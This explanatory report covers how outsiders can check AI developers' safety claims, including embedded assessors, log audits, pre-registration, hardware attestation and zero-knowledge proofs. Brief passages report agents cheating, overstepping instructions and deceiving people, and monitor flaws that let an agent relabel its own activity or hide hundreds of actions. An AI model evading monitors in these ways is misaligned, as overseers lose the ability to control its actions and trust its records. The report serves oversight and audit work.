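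The rules on publication were tighter than those for the Hugging Face report. METR produced a private report for each company and one public report of more than 300 pages about all four, according to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised it. The companies could approve which non-public evidence went into the public report, according to a copy of METR's announcement in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. A right of approval favours the developer more than a right to redact, because evidence stays out unless the company agrees to release it. In return, METR got inside access to four competing companies at once, which no outsider had been given before.

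The report documents 44 incidents in which agents cheated, overstepped their instructions or deceived people, according to secureainow's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. METR collected the incidents from published system cards, private reports by the companies and its own tests, so the number is not a total or a rate. A developer that looked hard for misbehaviour and reported ten cases would add more to the count than a careless one that reported none. The incidents are good evidence that such behaviour happens, but a poor guide to how often it happens or which company has the most of it.

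The project also found a flaw that only an insider could have found. A METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic in March, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports, among other flaws, that the software watched only activity that carried the label of a particular Anthropic tool, and that an agent could change its own label. If Anthropic had stated that it monitored 100% of that tool's activity, the figure would have matched its records but left out whatever an agent had relabelled. An outsider who saw only the published figure would have had no reason to doubt it.

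### Embedded assessors

*Embedded assessors* are outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access to its internal records. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host them and give them access like an employee's. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research (which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models), Transluce (which examines how developers test their models) and Goodfire (which studies models' inner workings).

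| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices in general | A set topic for each, such as misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind (METR) |
| Length | Ongoing | Six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo |
| Access | Much the same systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff; no access to internal Slack messages |
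| Veto over findings | None | None over unfavourable findings in Apollo's terms; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute in public | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion; Apollo can explain the effect |
| Delay | None reported | OpenAI can request one |
| Pay | METR's policy is to take none | METR's policy is the same; unclear for the other three |

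Anthropic's terms are better for exposing a distorted figure. Six METR employees have company laptops and offices, and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. But these terms apply only to METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* explains that evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers need permission to publish. One of them, SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, so the company can still stop an outside reviewer from publishing its findings on some of the most important danger figures.

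OpenAI's arrangement is narrower than its chief executive's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with them. Tomek Korbak, one of the three dismissed safety researchers, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. OpenAI responded that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

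Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to a rule thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If an engineer mentioned that an incident count left out weekends, for example, Apollo would have to find the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report that and explain how it limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and gives it some reason to answer, since a published refusal looks bad. But with the approved list also in place, OpenAI will often know which employee has been talking, and few people will want to be the source of an awkward number weeks after the dismissals.

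thezvi welcomes the four projects as useful but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which makes it closer to consulting than to inspection. METR's project is the most open-ended, because it can set its own priorities within the one training run.

An earlier pilot at OpenAI was more secretive. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let an agent hide hundreds of actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in late October. The evaluators weren't free to disclose what OpenAI had redacted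 from the summary. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

Charnock and colleagues recommend going further than either company has. They want continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least every quarter that states whether any redaction matters to the conclusions. Serious concerns that a developer doesn't resolve would go to its board. They also list unannounced visits as an option, which would make it harder for a developer to look better only while assessors are present, as Gujarat's plants could when they knew the date of an audit. Both companies still choose their own assessors, and the reported terms don't provide for sending unresolved disputes to anyone outside the company.

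Since the new terms began, METR has published one assessment of Anthropic, the heavily redacted report on how much AI had sped up the company's research by October. Because of the redactions, the public has had to rely more on METR's judgment than on the numbers behind it, even under the best terms so far. OpenAI's assessors have had less time. If they started when the company announced the agreements, Transluce's six weeks end in late December and Apollo's four months end in mid-March 2027.

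## Methods that could detect a distorted figure

Few outsiders have the access that METR has at Anthropic, but with much less they can still check a figure by comparing documents, looking for odd patterns in published scores or repeating a test. Other methods need the developer's cooperation because they use its logs or hardware. No method detects all six forms of distortion equally well, and weak testing is especially easy to miss.

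### Comparing what different audiences heard

An investigator can collect a developer's statements to different audiences about one quantity and check whether they refer to the same model, period and definition. Suppose a developer tells investors that AI does 60% of its research and tells a union that AI does 25%. Both could be true if the first figure counts lines of code and the second counts working hours. The developer would have chosen a convenient measure for each audience without stating anything false. If the model, period and definition all match, at least one figure is wrong, and the investigator knows which record to ask for.

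Comparing the documents a developer gives to different audiences is cheap and can be done now. It is particularly good at exposing delay, because dated documents show which audience was told first. But it misses a false figure that the developer repeats to everyone, and the most useful documents are often confidential. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a detailed proposal for outside audits of AI developers, suggests that auditors with access to both public and private documents compare them systematically.

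### Statistical signs

In Gujarat, an implausible number of pollution readings fell just below the legal limit. Developers' scores could show the same pattern around a safety threshold. Suppose 12 published scores fall within five points of a threshold. If nothing pushed them either way, each would have roughly an even chance of being above or below it. The chance that 10 or more would be below is

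(66 + 12 + 1) / 2^12 = 79/4,096, or about 2%

That would justify a closer look, but it wouldn't prove distortion. A developer may have retrained a dangerous model until it scored below the threshold, or decided not to release the models that scored above it, and thresholds are meant to prompt both responses. Few developers have enough comparable results for this test. One that released three models a year would need four years to produce 12 scores, even if all of them were close to the threshold.

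Arithmetic can sometimes expose a false score. On a test of 33 questions worth one mark each, a single run can score 48.5% (16 correct) or 51.5% (17 correct), but not 50%. The check fails if the developer averages several runs or gives partial credit, so it works best when the report describes the scoring.

Statistics can also show how little a reassuring result means. If testers attack a safeguard 300 times and never get through, they can rule out a failure rate above about 1% with 95% confidence, because 0.99^300 is about 5%. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 failed attempts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that developers state what such a result justifies, not just what the testers observed. After 300 failed attacks, a developer would report "probably below 1%" instead of "no failures".

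An analyst with the raw answers can check whether a developer chose a flattering measure by calculating the result under every reasonable scoring rule and setting. Researchers call this a *specification curve*. METR did something similar on a small scale with its three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol. A full analysis can involve many more choices, and Gringras identified 29 in one study of safety tests. If the published figure is near the most flattering end of the curve, the developer should explain why it chose that method.

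### Repeating the test

Independent re-testing is the most direct check on a capability score. An outsider runs the same test, or a new one of the same kind, and compares the results. Even an honest score will rarely match exactly. Suppose a developer reports 40% on a 200-question test and an outsider gets 48% on 200 new questions of equal difficulty. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.40 × 0.60/200 + 0.48 × 0.52/200) = 0.049

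The 8-point gap is only about 1.6 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 questions each, the same gap would be about 3.6 standard errors, which chance would be unlikely to produce.

Outside testers can expose false scores by re-testing a model. They can also expose weak testing if they work harder than the developer did to draw out the model's abilities. Re-testing can also reveal narrowed scope, as when Epoch AI found that the o3 model available to customers scored much lower than the one OpenAI had demonstrated. Re-running a test is not always enough, because a model can be made to score below its ability. Re-testing also cannot check an incident count or a staffing figure.

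The outsider also has to know exactly what the developer measured. Reuel and colleagues cite a claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on "MATH", a family of mathematics tests. Their tool traces the score to accuracy on one part of a particular version, MATH-500. An outsider who tested the model on the whole family might get a different score even if the original was correct. Such details are usually hard to find, since the typical benchmark in their collection had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for.

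How hard it is to check a figure depends mostly on access to the model and the test questions. Anyone who can pay for the computing can test a public model on public questions. Testing an unreleased model requires the developer's consent, and a private test needs an independent body to keep the questions secret so that developers can't train on them.

### Registering a test before running it

*Pre-registration* means writing down how a test will work before anyone sees the results. The evaluator records the questions, the scoring rule, the number of attempts, and the score that would change its conclusion. It deposits a dated copy that it can't alter, runs the test, and reports the results and any departures from the plan. For example, a developer that had promised to report the best of five attempts would have to explain a switch to the average.

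Medicine adopted advance registration of clinical trials after drug makers had often hidden evidence that drugs were ineffective or had side effects. Most countries now require it. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, adapts the idea to AI and points out that recent system cards from some of the largest developers give very little information about whether the company ran other tests that it didn't report. A registry would give readers a list of planned tests to compare with the system card.

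The developer can keep the plan private and publish only its *hash*, a short string of characters that a standard formula calculates from a file. Changing even one letter of the plan would change the hash, but nobody could work backwards from the hash to the plan. When the developer later shows the plan to an auditor, the auditor recalculates the hash and checks that it matches the published one. This lets a developer register a test about biological weapons without publishing the questions.

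Developers could adopt pre-registration now at little expense, but they could also get around it. A developer might try a test in private and register it only if it liked the result, or register ten tests and report three. Requiring a published outcome for every registered test, even if only "abandoned", would deal with the selective reporting, but only an inspection of the logs could reveal the private trials. Pre-registration also doesn't stop a developer from planning a weak test, though it lets experts criticise the plan before the developer has a result to defend.

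Gringras calls pre-registration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. A grant applicant on the funding site Manifund, who is developing a pre-registration tool, reports that Reuel and colleagues' collection had a pre-registration field that was empty for all 635 benchmarks.

### Auditing the logs

A test normally leaves a log of which model ran, when, with what settings and with what score. An auditor can use the logs to recalculate a published figure and look for results that the developer left out. Developers often publish averages or selected results rather than every run, so the auditor has to open each run's record and trace what happened to its score, or do this for a random sample to save time.

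Suppose a developer ran 40 evaluations and withheld four of them from its report. An auditor draws 10 runs at random from the full list. The chance that the first is not a withheld run is 36/40. If it isn't, the chance for the second is 35/39, and so on. The chance of missing all four is therefore

(36/40) × (35/39) × … × (27/31) = 0.30

If a developer has withheld 4 of 40 runs, an auditor who checks 10 of the 40 at random has about a 70% chance of finding at least one withheld run. Checking 20 raises the chance to about 95%. If the developer had withheld only one run, the chances would be 25% and 50%.

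This calculation requires a complete list of runs. If the developer left two of the four withheld runs off the list, the auditor would be choosing from 38 runs, only two of them withheld, and 10 draws would find at least one of those two 46% of the time. If it left off all four, the auditor could check every run on the list and find nothing wrong.

The auditor can check the list of runs against a separate source, such as the system that assigns jobs to chips. It picks jobs at random from that system and confirms that each one is in the list, much as METR traced messages back to agents after the Hugging Face attack. Staff who ran a missing test may also remember it. Brundage and colleagues suggest protected channels and rewards for employees who report what the developer left out. They also recommend that auditors assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason, which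 would restore some of the pressure to disclose that the unravelling argument describes.

A developer that knew which records an auditor wanted might change them first. One defence is *commit-and-sample*, in which the developer gives the auditor hashes of all its records before learning which ones the auditor will check. The auditor can then detect any later change to the records it checks. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies this approach to the use and further training of AI models. The method doesn't reveal records that the developer left out before calculating the hashes.

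*Compute accounting* means trying to explain how a developer used all its computing power. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how a data centre could keep a register of what its chips did, let a verifier re-run a sample of the jobs, and show that too little chip time remained for a secret training run. For example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the register explains 99% of them, 72,000 remain unexplained. That may be too few to train a large model, but it would be enough for 144 tests of 500 chip-hours each. Compute accounting is therefore better at finding hidden training runs than hidden evaluations.

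*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips that would securely report how much computing they had done. These reports could help check a promise like OpenAI's to give 20% of its computing power to one kind of safety research. The chips would need strong protection against tampering, and somebody would still have to decide which jobs counted as safety research.

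Auditors can already inspect logs if the developer agrees. A log audit can catch most forms of distortion, including delay, which auditors can detect from the date on each record. It is less reliable at detecting weak testing, because the logs show only what the testers tried, and it takes an expert to recognise what else they should have tried.

### Attestation step by step

A log audit depends on records that the developer controls. *Attestation* gives outsiders technical proof that a stated computation ran on a stated model. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system for safety tests that uses a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the computer's operator can't read or change. It works as follows:

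1. The sealed environment starts up and proves to both sides which software it is running. The developer sends in its encrypted model and the auditor sends in the encrypted test. The environment calculates a hash of each, which serves as a fingerprint.
2. The environment decrypts both and runs the test. The auditor never sees the model's weights, and the developer never sees the questions.
3. The hardware signs a statement that links the two fingerprints to the score, using a secret key that is built into the chip. The signed statement goes into a public log.
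4. When a customer later uses the model, it runs in another sealed environment. This environment compares the model's fingerprint with the one in the log and stops if they differ. The customer receives proof that the answer came from the tested model.

The last step would have shown immediately that customers of o3 and Llama 4 had a different model from the one with the advertised score.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud service that ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, compressed to four bits per weight. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations. They report that this cost 2.2 times as much as running the model on an ordinary processor without protection, and 21.7 times as much as running it on a graphics processor (GPU), the usual chip for AI models.

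The second number, 21.7, seems to understate the overhead because it compares the unprotected processor with the GPU. According to the paper's price table, 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) cost $5.80 in the sealed environment, $2.61 on the unprotected processor and $0.12 on the GPU. The sealed environment therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The prototype was also about 100 times slower than the GPU. Most of this overhead came from using an ordinary processor, which Amazon's system required, not from the protection.

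Compression may also lower a model's score. The compressed model scored 51.4% on general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on the GPU, although other differences in the set-up may explain part of the gap. If a developer attested a compressed model's score on a dangerous task and then released the full model, the signature would be valid but the score could understate the danger. The system can prove that one model is a compressed version of the other, but not that they are equally capable.

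Newer hardware has largely solved the problem of speed. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models much larger than the prototype's on up to eight protected GPUs in one machine. Protection reduced speed by about 1% to 3% when they configured the software well, compared with 30% to 40% with some standard set-ups. A model with 229 billion parameters, almost 30 times as many as the prototype's, lost about 1.5% on four GPUs. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in reporting low figures. But a 2026 survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, also gives an overhead of under 7% for a model the size of the prototype's and almost none for one with 70 billion parameters.

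Asad and Grunseid measured speed and assumed that the protection worked. They didn't measure the time needed for start-up or attestation, or test models spread over several machines. Users must trust the company that makes the hardware, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack sealed environments. Running the same test on several makers' hardware would make a false result harder to produce, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the model.

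Even perfect attestation would prove only that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test. The developer could run ten attested tests and publish only the best result, unless the system recorded every attempt in the public log. It could also choose an easy test. The fingerprint would need to cover the model's weights and the instructions, tools and safeguards around it, because any of these can change how the model behaves.

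Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use. The technology needed for 15 of them was already in commercial products, though this does not mean that they were reliable enough for regulation. None was adequate when a state with advanced capabilities ran the model. A company under ordinary legal pressure is easier to check, but attestation still works best for developers that want to prove they are honest.

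More ambitious hardware could verify more figures. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that can verify what the chip does. A developer could then prove how much computing it had used to train a model without revealing its training methods. Nobody has shown that such cases can withstand determined attackers at scale. Scher and Thiergart expected most of the verification methods they reviewed to need years of development, but noted that physical inspections can often replace missing technology if the inspected party allows them.

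### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* is a mathematical way to prove a statement without revealing anything else. A developer could use one to prove that a model with a certain fingerprint gave a certain answer, without revealing the model's weights. Unlike attestation, this doesn't require trust in a hardware maker.

The obstacle is the amount of computing these proofs require. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a leading system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters, though checking the proof took only about two seconds. Another system needs 150 seconds per token for a model with 8 billion parameters, according to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026). Both models are far smaller than the most capable ones. At the second system's speed, a 500-token answer would take about 21 hours to prove,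 and a test with 500 such answers would take more than a year on one machine.

*Towards Verifiable AI* proposes a shortcut that checks only selected paths through the network and takes milliseconds. Its proofs are about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM, and they include some of the model's weights, so the developer gives up a little secrecy. In September 2026, Ansari judged that zero-knowledge proofs of model use had foundational research behind them but still lacked key components and were roughly 5 to 10 years away. Ansari found no vendor that offered them.

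### Secrets, security and dangerous questions

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit what outsiders see. Their logs can reveal how they train models, which rivals would want to know. They fear leaks more if the same auditor works for several developers. Merging companies face a similar problem, and often use a "clean team" whose members can see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it could give one side an advantage. Developers could likewise have auditors work on site or on monitored laptops, and split the most sensitive material among several people. Attestation protects confidential information further, because the auditor never needs to see the model.

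Security is a harder objection to answer, because every extra person or connection with access to a model's weights gives a thief another target. Brundage and colleagues suggest background checks and a device called a *data diode*, which lets information out of a data centre but not in. It could send out a small, agreed set of facts, such as whether the centre was still running the model the auditor had checked. The developer would control what the device sent, so an auditor would first need to confirm that the facts were accurate.

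A good answer key for a test about biological weapons could help someone make such a weapon. This risk justifies keeping the test questions and answers from the public, but it doesn't justify hiding the number of attempts or the scoring rule. An independent body with the right security clearance could hold the test material. The auditor may also need to hide it from the developer, which might otherwise train its model on the answers. Brundage and colleagues recommend test environments that the company can't monitor, and a promise from the company not to keep or train on the test material.

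Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have reportedly tried an arrangement of this kind, using software from the nonprofit OpenMined and protected Nvidia hardware. The trial used only small models that weren't in commercial use. Another suggestion is to have AI summarise sensitive files so that the auditor doesn't need to read them. METR has encountered credulous AI reviewers, so an auditor would at least need to compare a random sample of the summaries with the originals.

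### How much confidence an audit can give

An "independent audit" could mean anything from a few weeks of testing to permanent access to a developer's systems. Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* to distinguish between such audits. The costs below are their rough estimates, and the dates are their forecasts from January 2026. The forecasts for the top two levels depend on major investment beginning soon.

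| Level | What the auditor gets | What it could find | What it would miss | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks or months with one system and some internal documents | Obvious dangerous abilities; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Intentional concealment; abilities that take skill to draw out | $300,000–$600,000 | Now |
| 2, moderate | Months with several systems, samples of logs, computing records and staff | Carelessness; selective use of favourable results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
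| 3, high | Years of access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous checks by several teams, surprise inspections and attestation | Deliberate deception, including selective disclosure and small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

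Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all developers of advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI have some of the access that the higher levels require, but they lack the authority to examine whatever they choose.

The second level is the first that offers a real chance of finding withheld results like those in the sampling example, because an auditor would repeat a sample of the developer's own tests and inspect its logs. But the auditor assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving them, so a developer that kept some runs off the list could still pass.

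The scope of the audit also matters. An auditor could correctly find that a developer's main product was safe and still miss a more dangerous model that only its staff used. Readers could then wrongly take the finding to cover the whole company. To avoid this, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine companies as a whole and report what they left out.

Cost is a weak objection to outside audits of the largest developers, since Anthropic earns $1 million in minutes. The shortage of skilled auditors is a more serious problem. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of the most advanced models. Several of Brundage's many co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get more work if developers adopted the paper's recommendations.

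### Who should choose and pay the auditor

Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's pay shouldn't depend on what it finds, but that this isn't enough, because an auditor may still be lenient with a company in the hope of being hired again or keeping its access. They note that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries, as it did in Gujarat. Illinois's new law nevertheless allows companies to choose their own auditors.

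The paper discusses several other ways to fund audits: insurers, a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy, and business customers in high-risk sectors. It suggests that insurers and regulators deserve particular attention but doesn't recommend any single model, because there is little evidence about which works best. It says that from the third assurance level up, someone other than the audited company must pay. The fourth level also requires several audit teams that the company hasn't chosen.

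An insurer wants an accurate estimate of the losses it might have to cover, so it has good reason to hire a strict auditor. But it has less reason to care about harm its policies exclude or damage far beyond its maximum payout, and a catastrophe could involve both. A public fund avoids this problem, though the regulator in charge would need enough expertise to tell a good auditor from a cheap one. Random assignment from an approved list, as in the Gujarat experiment, would make it harder for developers to choose a lenient auditor, if there were enough qualified auditors to fill the list.

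Brundage and colleagues also propose that lead auditors not own shares in the company they audit, and that people who move between developers and auditors normally wait before working on an audit. In other industries, an audit firm's independence comes into question if one client provides more than about 10% to 15% of its fees. That limit would be hard to apply with only a handful of possible clients. The proposal also includes a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the one the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. This body could have a second team repeat part of an audit, similar to the back-checks in Gujarat.

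### Which method catches which distortion

The ratings below are judgements based on how the methods work. They assume that the people using each method are competent and honest, and that the log auditor has a complete list of runs.

| Method | False statement | Omission | Delay | Favourable measure | Weak testing | Narrowed scope | Cost and readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing statements | Partly | Partly | Well | Partly | No | Partly | Low; ready, but many documents are confidential |
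| Statistical signs | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | Low; ready, but needs many results or raw data |
| Re-testing | Well | Partly | No | Well | Partly | Partly | Low for public models, higher for private ones; ready |
| Pre-registration | No | Well | Partly | Well | Partly | Partly | Low; ready but hardly used |
| Log audit | Well | Well | Well | Well | Partly | Well | About $1 million or more as part of a level 2 audit; possible with the developer's consent |
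| Attestation | Well | No | No | No | No | Partly | Small loss of speed on new hardware; works on one machine, unproven for full-scale audits |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Well | No | No | No | No | Partly | Very high; years of research needed for large models |
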